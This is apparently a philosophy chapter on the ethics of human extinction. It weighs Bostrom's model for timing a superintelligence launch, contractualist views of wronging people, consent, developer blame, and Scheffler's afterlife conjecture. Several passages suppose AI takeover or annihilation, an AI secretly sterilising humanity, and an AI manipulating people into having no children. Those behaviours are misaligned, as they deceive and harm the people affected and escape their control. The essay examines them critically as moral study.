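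If humanity ended because people stopped having children, they would have more than a century of warning. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it is always a harm to be brought into existence, and he would like humanity to die out this way. But he allows that the final generation might live so badly that creating some new people to help them would be justified. In what he calls phased extinction, the population would shrink in stages, with each generation having a few children to support it. This proposal is attractive on a view that counts only people alive now, though for a reason Benatar would dislike. That view gives no weight to the children born to help or to the misery of the last generation, because none of them exist yet.

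Without phasing, people who are children now would bear the burden. A woman who is seventy today would notice little practical difference, since for the rest of her life there would be plenty of younger adults to work in hospitals and repair power lines. A boy born this year would turn eighty in a world where nobody was under eighty. If the roughly 2 billion children now alive each spent their last 20 years in conditions so bad that those years were worth nothing to them, they would lose 40 billion years of good life in total. That is one eighth of what people now alive would lose if everyone were killed suddenly. The loss would be greater if those years were worse than nothing, but it would have to be eight times as great for Childless ending to be as bad for people now alive as Asteroid.

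So a voluntary ending is not free, even on an equivalence view, which sees no harm in being extinct as such. It also matters whether a successor is available. In Peaceful succession, AI systems could grow the food and nurse the last survivors. They could not supply grandchildren, but they could remove much of the physical hardship. Peaceful succession would then be better than Childless ending for people now alive, even if the machines' own civilisation were of no value whatever. (Scheffler thinks that the loss of posterity would damage lives much earlier than old age, which would raise the cost of both.)

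### A gamble on much longer lives

All these figures assume that people who escape a catastrophe have about 40 years left. Bostrom argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could extend that by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

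His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. If the launch goes well, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. When the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so people could expect to live about 1,400 years more. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of that. Remaining life expectancy with a launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and without one it is 40 years. Launching gives the higher figure if

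x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

In other words, launching raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everybody is about 97 per cent or more.

The general version of the threshold allows for other death rates and for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it, and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The expected value of going without superintelligence is q₀/m₀, the quality of each year times the expected number of years. The expected value of launching is (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. If life is equally good before and after the launch, launching is better when x is below 97.1 per cent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent.

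The threshold is much lower if superintelligence cures many diseases but does not affect ageing. Suppose people can then expect 60 more years of life instead of 40. Then m₁ is 1/60, and the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent, if quality of life stays the same, and 66.7 per cent if it doubles. These are still far higher risks than anyone accepts from a power station, but the original figure depended heavily on the assumption about ageing.

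Life expectancy is an average over possible outcomes. If launching carries a 96 per cent risk that everyone dies at once, it still raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but only because people would live so long in the other 4 per cent of cases.

The model applies the deprivation account with a different baseline. If people could otherwise have had 1,400 years, then a man who dies of a stroke at eighty loses nearly everything he might have had, as does a child who dies in an AI attack. On that baseline, people now alive lose 11.2 trillion years of life in Asteroid and almost 10.9 trillion in Childless if it ends without superintelligence. These losses look similar, but they still differ by 320 billion years. A longer baseline cannot make a killing as good as a natural death, though it can make an ordinary lifespan seem less worth protecting and so make people readier to gamble with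 it.

### When to launch

Safety research may lower the risk while people wait. Bostrom therefore asks how long a delay would be best for people now alive. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same fraction each year, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the continuous rate of decline. The delay that gives the greatest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative.

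One consequence is easier to see if we rearrange the formula. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was to begin with, and if it is already lower, there is no reason to wait. When safety work cuts the risk by 50 per cent a year, that level is about 3 per cent. When it cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the level is about 19 per cent, and when it cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, it is about 69 per cent. Slow progress justifies launching at a terrible risk because people would die of old age before things improved much. (Since the launch depends on a level of risk and not on a date, recalculating every year does not put it off for ever, as one online commenter feared.)

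The delays change under other assumptions, and the table here gives some examples from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the first set of results keeps the changes made in the columns before it.

| Risk of killing everyone now, and how fast it falls | Years of life only | 3 per cent discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns to longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
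| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% a year | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

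One entry in the original is almost certainly a mistake. It gives a delay of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the same as for an 80 per cent risk, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

The discount rate measures how much less people value a year of life for each year it is delayed. It matters more than the delays in the table suggest. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. In the simple choice between now and never, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure holds only if people value a year of life more than a thousand years away as highly as next year.

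Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises the threshold again, to about 72 per cent. The last column reflects that most people would rather add ten years to a life of thirty than to a life of 1,390. Few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying today. With a degree of caution that Bostrom takes from health economics research, the threshold falls to about 61 per cent, which is far below 97 but still higher than most people would expect.

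For nearly everyone alive today, some of the longest delays amount to never launching. With a 3 per cent discount rate, a 99 per cent risk and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is 825 years from now. At the model's death rate, about nine of today's 8 billion people would still be alive then.

The constant death rate is a more serious problem for short delays. If one person in forty dies each year, about 200 million people die during a year's wait. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. The model overstates the figure because it gives everyone the same yearly risk, whereas most people alive now are young and will not die for decades. If 0.8 per cent died each year and safety work cut the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk at launch would be about 6 per cent, not 19. The share of today's population who die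 each year will rise as they age, so for longer waits the true figure lies between the two. Still, the eight-month delay in the first row of the table would become several years.

Bostrom also divides the wait into two phases, before and after AI systems with the necessary abilities exist. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such systems appear, since researchers can then test the systems themselves. In most of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. When he also considers tests, the best plan is to launch soon if they go well and keep working if they do not.

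A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would weaken the case for building it quickly. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that treatments will slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years might then make sense, because most of us would still be alive. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models safety progress in great detail. The complaint is fair, because most of his tables assume that the death rate will not change without superintelligence. For anyone who expects good anti-ageing drugs by 2050, those tables are biased towards haste.

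### Income instead of years

The economist Charles Jones published a related model in 2024. In Bostrom's summary, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any given year. Jones found that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

Suppose, for example, that the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that a year of life is now worth six times a person's annual consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is just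 over 4 per cent.

Jones also found that the planner should tolerate far more risk if the AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. People who are already rich gain little from more income, but they still want to stay alive. A person can therefore consistently accept a large extinction risk for a cure for ageing and refuse the same risk for economic growth. Most of the difference between the two models comes from whether AI is assumed to lower death rates, which is a reason to examine Bostrom's medical assumption before the rest of his argument.

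### Old and young, rich and poor

Individual life expectancies can differ widely from the average. A woman of eighty might have 8 years left and a girl of ten might have 70. With no discounting, the woman gains from a launch if the risk is below 99.4 per cent, and the girl if it is below 95 per cent, so their interests hardly differ. At a 3 per cent discount rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, the woman's threshold is about 80 per cent and the girl's about 31 per cent. If the risk is between those two figures, a launch is a good bet for the woman but a bad one for the girl.

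Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. The old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He finds that giving priority to the worse off, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly, generally favours launching sooner. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

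How priority applies to age is less clear, because there are several ways to decide who is worse off. The old have the stronger claim if the worse off are those with fewer years left, but the young do if the worse off are those who have lived fewer years so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to fifty. He thinks the ten-year-old does not have a better claim to the drug merely from having lived fewer years. It seems fairer to compare how long each person will live in total, which makes their claims equal.

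The main threat to Bostrom's result is what he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If this is right, people have less to gain from superintelligence, the old have little to lose, and the young could lose most of what matters to them. The best launch date would then be significantly later. Bostrom suspects that the view rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still value life at eighty, but not much evidence about whether the thousandth year would be worth as much as the eightieth.

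The calculation also assumes that a successful launch benefits everybody. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else's life expectancy stayed the same, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the now-or-never threshold would be about 77 per cent. But any risk at all would make the launch a loss for the other nine in ten. Giving priority to the worse off would then favour delay if, as seems likely, the poor were the last to get the treatment.

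### Killing 97 per cent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A commenter on the online version of the paper proposed a bargain that he thought exposed a flaw in the reasoning, in which a launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years. About 7.8 billion people would die, and the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life ahead of them. People now alive have 320 billion years left in total, so in the simple model the bargain is better than doing nothing.

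Most people would find the bargain monstrous. The commenter argues that if we reject it, we cannot accept Bostrom's gamble. He adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the gamble worse, because it has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, whereas the bargain leaves 240 million people who could rebuild and have children.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and the later models add considerations that it omits. He added that killing people in a lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the figures were the same. Even if everyone had an equal chance in the lottery, the outcome would be very unequal, with most people dead and a few living for centuries, whereas the gamble on technology would have the same outcome for everyone.

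The first reply is correct, but it does not fully answer the objection. In the life-years model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it has reached 32 per cent. The matching bargain would kill more than 2.5 billion people, which is hardly more acceptable. The point about equality is stronger. If it is bad for some people to have vastly more than others, even when everyone had the same chance, then the bargain is worse than the gamble in that respect. But this depends on valuing equality of outcome, which is not part of a sum of life-years. Such a sum also cannot settle whether it matters who does the killing or whether people have agreed to the risk, because these are questions about right and wrong.

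The commenter's other point gives weight to the survivors' descendants, so it goes beyond the interests of people now alive. It repeats Parfit's comparison of the two wars, with an added benefit.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected to Bostrom's whole approach. He was surprised that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to the distant future, had written a paper that considered only people alive today. He also accused Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusions, since he could always say that they followed from the person-affecting perspective and were not his own views.

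Bostrom does state the restriction plainly. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, for future work, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might be part of a more complicated view and therefore worth studying separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the abstract's image of surgery on a dying patient is much easier to remember than the qualifications, and Häggström worries about readers with the power to act on it.

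This restriction changes the answer considerably. Binder reached a similar conclusion earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In the model, it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, and selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even greater risks. Someone who counts only the years of life of the present generation is in a similar position to those selfish actors, except that they care about 8 billion people.

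Häggström also complained that the analysis measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he suspects that such concerns roughly cancel out. This argument covers only affection between people now alive, not a wish for humanity to continue, which belongs to the reasons version of the present-only standpoint.

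In Bostrom's model, the value of a failed launch depends only on the years people lived before it. An AI takeover that leads to a flourishing machine civilisation therefore has the same value as annihilation by AI that leaves a dead planet.

A failed launch could still be worse than death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, and he treats this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. That reasoning holds only if the survivors would live tolerably well. Several commenters feared that an AI, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in permanent servitude. Suppose that a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, and a successful one gave them 1,400 good years. Even with no discounting, launching would then be better than never launching only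 if the risk of failure were below about 49 per cent.

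## Being killed, dying out by choice, and who is to blame

If an asteroid kills eight billion people, they lose as many years of life as they would if a company's product killed them, but only in the second case is someone to blame. The total years lost doesn't measure whether anyone wronged them.

Contractualism is a theory of what it is to wrong someone. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suppose a factory owner wants to dump waste in a river rather than buy a filter, and the waste would make a family downstream ill. The family's objection to a principle that allows dumping is much stronger than the owner's objection to one that forbids it, so the family can reasonably reject the principle that allows it, and dumping is wrong.

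Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, identify two restrictions that Scanlon places on such objections. People cannot appeal to impersonal values, for example by saying that a universe without music would be poorer. They must also object as individuals, so a billion people with headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

### Four reasons against causing extinction

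In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why it might be wrong to cause or allow extinction:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would put an end to rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. In her view, wronging people means failing to take their interests into account. If a couple follow a principle that lets them remain childless, the child they might have had never exists to bear a burden, so there is nobody on whose behalf to object. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

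The loss of civilisation does not count as a reason because it is impersonal. A living composer who was heartbroken to learn that nobody would ever hear her work again would have a complaint, but it would be about her own suffering, so it belongs with the psychological traumas.

Pain, early death and trauma happen to people who exist and can object, so a contractualist will condemn AI takeover and AI annihilation as firmly as any other killing. A contractualist will have more trouble explaining why killing everyone is so much worse than killing one person, since each victim has the same complaint however many others die.

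Finneron-Burns concludes that if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of current people, nobody could reject a principle that allowed it, and it would not be wrong. Childless ending is meant to meet this condition but may not. The adults who stop having children this year choose to do so, but a boy born this year, who may be among the last survivors, has no say. Once he is old enough to have children, he and his contemporaries can only pass the same problem on to somebody younger.

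The boy has a real objection to a principle that lets everyone remain childless whatever the consequences. But a woman who does not want a child has a strong objection to one that requires her to have one, because it would take over her body and perhaps twenty years of her life. A better principle might let her remain childless as long as she and her generation do what they can for the last survivors, such as saving money for them or building machines to nurse them. I see no reason for the boy to reject that principle, though much would depend on how well the machines worked.

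### Complaints from people who wanted humanity to go on

The most direct objection to Finneron-Burns is that people who never live do have a complaint. One defence of this claim is that never existing is as bad as living a life with nothing good or bad in it. But almost any principle affects who is born, so some possible people would always have grounds to reject it, and hardly any principle would be acceptable. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this problem by appealing to benefits instead of burdens, using Parfit's idea that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. On their view, if we could have given someone a happy life and did not, we have failed to take account of an interest they would have had.

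Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that we wrong possible people, whom the present-only standpoint excludes. An objector who takes that standpoint has to identify someone now alive whom voluntary extinction wrongs.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, come closer to doing so. They argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity and whose sacrifices would become less worthwhile. Most of those people are dead, but some people who made such sacrifices are still alive. A man of seventy, for example, might have ruined his health in 1986 as a volunteer in the Chernobyl cleanup so that later generations could live safely nearby. Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, hold that if someone goes beyond the call of duty at great cost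 to make a greater good possible for others, failing to promote that good wrongs that person.

This is the best objection from a present-only standpoint, because its victim is alive and can speak for himself. It also exposes a gap in Childless ending, where everyone freely stops having children without necessarily agreeing to the end of humanity. A woman can choose to have no children while counting on other people to have them. If everyone reasons as she does, they may all regret the result, and the man from Chernobyl may regret it more than most.

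Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. In the Chernobyl case, people have lived more safely for forty years because of what the volunteer did, so perhaps his sacrifice has already achieved its purpose. If success required people to go on living there for ever, no sacrifice for posterity could succeed. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that existence can be a benefit and that such benefits matter.

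The volunteer's complaint still seems to have some force, but not enough to require anyone to have a child for his sake. It might oblige people to hear his objection and think hard before letting humanity end. So her conclusion still holds for people now alive, provided the last generation is looked after.

### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

Benatar distinguishes two ways humanity could end. In a killing-extinction, something kills the members of the species until none are left. In a dying-extinction, they die naturally and nobody replaces them. He accepts only a dying-extinction, which people would bring about by choosing not to have children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group, holds a similar view.

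A dying-extinction can happen without anyone choosing it, for example if a virus made everyone infertile. Whether people are killed or die out is therefore a separate question from whether they agreed to their extinction.

| | With everyone's agreement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing-extinction | Everyone agrees to a painless death | Asteroid, AI takeover, AI annihilation |
| Dying-extinction | Childless ending, Peaceful succession | A virus or an AI makes everyone infertile |

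If an AI secretly sterilised the whole population and then waited a century, it would kill nobody, and everyone might live as long as before. Yet it would wrong everyone who wanted a child, and perhaps also those who did not, because it would have taken the decision away from them. A developer could not excuse such a system by saying that it had caused no deaths. Gradual change is also a dying-extinction, but it is so slow that people alive today have little to agree to or refuse.

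### An AI that persuades everyone to stop

Torres considers an AI so persuasive that it convinces everyone in the world that Benatar is right that having children is wrong. The result is the same as in Childless ending. If the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody, someone who holds an equivalence view would presumably have no objection.

Whether people die out by choice depends largely on what counts as coercion. An AI that threatened parents would clearly be coercing them, and one that forged medical studies would be deceiving them. But a system could do neither and still leave people with little real choice. It might learn that a man is grieving for a child who died and bring up parenthood whenever he is at his lowest, while telling him only true things.

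One test is whether the persuasion would still work if people knew how the AI was doing it and what it wanted. A doctor can tell a patient, "I am showing you these figures because I want you to stop smoking," without making the figures less convincing. The grieving man would probably feel used if he learned why the AI chose the moments it did.

Another test is whether the AI could just as easily have persuaded the same people to have six children each. If so, their agreement owes more to the AI's skill than to the strength of the case against having children. People also need access to critics whom the AI does not control, and time to change their minds while they can still have children, which may no longer be possible for a woman at fifty.

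An AI could pass these tests and still want the planet for itself. A selfish motive does not make honest persuasion coercive, just as a salesman's commission does not make an accurate description of a car fraudulent. But people deciding whether to believe the AI would have good reason to want to know its motive. And if all eight billion people agreed on something so contentious, that alone would be grounds for suspecting that the AI had not persuaded them honestly.

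### Asteroid and AI annihilation

Annihilation by an asteroid or by AI would harm the victims equally if the deaths were alike, but only the AI would have been made by people. Suppose a government had enough money to remove a 1 per cent risk of one or the other. If only the victims' losses matter, it should have no preference. Some people would rather prevent AI annihilation, perhaps because they think dying through somebody's recklessness is worse than dying through bad luck. That preference is understandable, but the difference seems small compared with the loss of everyone's life. Few people would accept a 2 per cent risk from an asteroid to avoid a 1 per cent risk from AI.

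The cause makes a much greater difference to what particular people must do. Everyone may have some duty to help prevent a disaster, but an AI company has a stronger duty not to create one. Similarly, a passer-by might be excused for not risking his life to put out a fire, but a man who is about to start one has no such excuse. Responsibility depends more on whether people can control the danger than on whether it is natural. If astronomers had found the asteroid ten years earlier and governments had refused to pay for a mission to deflect it, its victims could blame those governments.

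A few thousand people might build an AI system that kills everyone, including a farmer in Malawi who had never used a computer. For the farmer, this would be much more like being killed by a stranger's negligence than like suicide. It is therefore misleading to describe AI annihilation as humanity destroying itself, as people sometimes do.

### Whether an AI could be to blame

An AI would need to be able to understand moral reasons and act on them to be blameworthy. A system that kills people in pursuit of paperclips, with no grasp of why killing is wrong, is more like an escaped tiger than a murderer. A system that fully understood what it was doing to people and could have done otherwise would be a better candidate for blame. Philosophers disagree about whether it would also need to be conscious.

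If the AI is not to blame and its makers could not have predicted what it would do, it may seem that nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. AI annihilation would then be morally much like Asteroid, a terrible event that wronged no one.

The makers of an AI system can be responsible for deaths it causes even if they did not predict exactly how it would kill people. Similarly, an owner who knows a tiger is dangerous but keeps it behind a weak fence is responsible if it attacks a visitor, even if the owner could not have known which visitor it would attack. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A developer who has given such a warning cannot later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

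Blaming the AI would not excuse its makers either. If a man hands a loaded gun to someone he knows is violent, and that person shoots somebody, both are to blame. On a contractualist view, developers also could not excuse themselves by saying that a competitor would have built the system if they had not. People could surely reject a principle that lets anyone risk everybody's lives so long as someone else would do it anyway, because every company in the race could use it as an excuse.

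If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to assign blame. That would not make it less wrong, just as a murder is no less wrong if the killer leaves no witnesses. But the threat of a lawsuit or prison cannot deter it, because no court would survive to hear the case. Any accountability has to come while extinction is still only a risk.

### Negligence without harm

A drunk driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still treated the children badly. Beard and Kaczmarek describe an argument that starts from cases like this, where negligence wrongs people even though luck saves them from harm. Its defenders want to extend it to people who never exist, but it applies more easily to people who do exist. If a company launches an AI that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and everyone survives, the company may still have wronged eight billion people.

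Finneron-Burns agrees that we can wrong someone without harming them. She explains this using standpoints, which are sets of characteristics and interests that a person might have. If a man fires a rifle through the windows of a house for fun, anyone can object from the standpoint of a person asleep inside, even if the house turns out to be empty. She denies only that existence can be one of a standpoint's interests.

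Not every risk is negligent, or nobody could drive at all. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for telling the difference. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. If the accident would kill eight billion people, even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a chance of 1 per cent amounts to 80 million. On this test, a developer would have to take precautions that would be absurd for almost any other product.

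The formula does not settle whether a launch is acceptable. If the precaution is to wait, the developer will count deaths from disease in the meantime as part of B. The formula then becomes a version of Bostrom's calculation and does not account for whether anyone agreed to the risk.

### Prospects beforehand and harm afterwards

Contractualists disagree about how to assess a risk when nobody knows who will suffer. Some judge it *ex ante*, by what each person can expect beforehand, and others judge it *ex post*, by the harm that somebody ends up suffering. Suppose a vaccine protects a million children from a disease that would leave them unable to walk, but it kills one child whom nobody can identify in advance. The vaccine improves every child's prospects, so they all gain *ex ante*. But *ex post*, one child has died so that others could walk, and that child has the most serious complaint.

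The approaches also differ over extinction. Suppose one technology gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone together. Each person's risk is the same with either technology, and both have 8 million expected deaths. But the separate risks will almost certainly kill about 8 million people, while the shared risk will probably kill no one. If contractualists weight the worst individual complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the technology that could end humanity is less objectionable. That will appal anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad. It is less absurd if only people alive today count, though it still seems strange to prefer one technology when the expected deaths are equal.

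Judging a launch by people's prospects supports Bostrom's view. If a launch raises everyone's life expectancy, nobody seems to have a complaint beforehand. But people's prospects differ, and a ten-year-old girl whose prospects it worsens can object before anything has gone wrong.

Better prospects are not always enough. The philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that picks healthy people at random and gives their organs to patients who would otherwise die. Each death saves at least two lives, so everyone can expect to live longer, but the idea horrifies most people. A failed launch is in one respect more like the vaccine, because nobody would be using the victims' deaths to save others. But nobody could refuse a launch the way parents can usually refuse a vaccine.

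### Consent and the surgery analogy

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery is useful for weighing the odds, but a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. A developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who never asked for it and people who refused.

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that launching a superintelligence would require informed consent, as surgery does. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since one refusal could stop the launch, so he settles for a solid majority of the world's population.

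A majority vote does not provide the individual consent that a surgeon needs, because 60 patients cannot agree to an operation on the other 40. If 60 per cent of the world voted to launch an AI that might kill everyone, 3.2 billion people would face a risk they had not accepted. The vote could give the launch the kind of legitimacy a government has when it builds a dam above a town. That would be far better than a decision by one company, but such legitimacy normally comes with limits on what the majority may do to everyone else, and those limits probably would not allow a serious chance of killing them all.

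It would also be hard to inform the voters. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, while Yudkowsky has put the chance that AI will annihilate us above 95 per cent. A surgeon with estimates that far apart could hardly tell a patient the risk. Children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote.

A defender of launching can reply that refusing to launch also decides for everyone. A woman with a failing heart might want to take the risk, and a ban would leave her to die. Her complaint deserves an answer, but launching is like a treatment that might kill everyone else in the hospital, and a surgeon who refused to give it to her would not be wronging her. If she could take the risk alone, nobody would have much reason to stop her.

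Someone might also argue that people would agree if they understood their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone. Doctors sometimes operate on an unconscious patient because they presume she would agree, but they may not presume this of a patient who can answer for herself.

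When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but an analysis of the risks could still help. One can study how a launch would affect people's interests without saying who should decide on it. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so people will need to know which way to push it. He thinks the person-affecting view may be only one component of a fuller view, or one party in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories are each given some influence because nobody is sure which is right.

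This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery analogy, since most readers will picture a patient who has signed a consent form. It also doesn't explain how the parties in the parliament would bargain. A party that cared about future generations might accept a later launch as a compromise. But a party that thought of consent as surgeons do would not trade it for better odds, because a patient's refusal stands even when the operation has a 99 per cent success rate.

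## How far present lives depend on what comes after them

If an AI system kills a woman with forty years left to live, she loses those years. If she instead lives all forty knowing that nobody will come after her, she might find them worth much less. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that most of us would react this way if we learned that humanity was about to end. If he is right, Childless ending harms people now alive in a way that a count of their remaining years leaves out. Whether Peaceful succession does them the same harm depends on what they think of their successors.

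Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives that other people lead after one's own death. He does not believe in a religious afterlife, and his claims are mainly about people who share his disbelief. The lectures became the core of the book *Death and the Afterlife*, which includes commentaries by the philosophers Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny.

### The doomsday and infertility scenarios

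Scheffler imagines a person who knows that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks almost everyone would be troubled by this, even though they would not live to see it. If so, we care about things other than our own experiences. A critic might say that we would mind only the distress of thinking about the asteroid. Scheffler answers that the thought would not distress us unless the Earth's destruction itself mattered to us.

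He also predicts that many people would lose interest in their current activities. Cancer research is an example, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value would come from helping people for many decades after that. The same is largely true of political campaigns, new buildings and environmental protection. People would be less eager to have children who would die within a month of them. They would probably lose the least interest in pursuits aimed at comfort or pleasure.

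Scheffler agrees that it is pointless to pursue a goal one cannot reach, but he thinks the example shows more than that. Many cancer researchers work towards a cure they do not expect to see in their own lifetimes. Their project would survive their own deaths but not the deaths of everyone else.

The doomsday scenario includes the violent death of everyone we love who outlives us, which would horrify most people whatever they felt about humanity. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a natural life, yet people sink into apathy. The government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, and the main character rarely enjoys music, food or wine any more.

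Scheffler admits that a novel has no special authority, but he finds James's picture plausible enough to build on. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. The scenario resembles Childless ending, except that nobody chose it. People who had chosen such an ending might well bear it better, but they would still know that nobody was coming after them.

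Scheffler doubts two explanations of why the last generation would be upset. One is that they would fear only an old age without nurses or farmers. If so, he replies, caregiving robots would let them face the end of humanity as calmly as people now face their own deaths, which he finds impossible to believe. The other is that they would merely be disappointed, having grown up expecting humanity to continue. He replies that people who knew from childhood that they were the last might never acquire confidence in their activities. Both replies rest on his sense of what is plausible. But if he is right about the robots, machines that only nursed the last survivors would not reduce this loss.

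### Losing confidence and being right to lose it

Scheffler separates three claims about how what matters depends on other people living on after us:

- The attitudinal claim: if we lost our confidence that others would live on, many things would matter less to us.
- The evaluative claim: many things are in fact less valuable if nobody lives on.
- The justificatory claim: we have good reason to attach importance to many things only if others live on.

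The afterlife conjecture predicts people's attitudes, so it directly supports only the attitudinal claim. To show that we also accept the other two claims, Scheffler imagines that humanity has no future and an all-powerful being offers either to restore it or to give people a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity has one. Either would revive their interest in life, but most people would think the drug a poor substitute. They seem to believe that their activities need humanity to have a real future.

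Scheffler concedes that people could be wrong to believe this, though he thinks the belief is hard to deny for cancer research or for efforts to keep a community going. He is less sure about a historian who abandons a study of Bulgarian military history after learning that humanity will soon die out. The historian may be making a mistake, since the battles are as interesting as ever, or he may have discovered that the value of his research depended on its place in a continuing human history.

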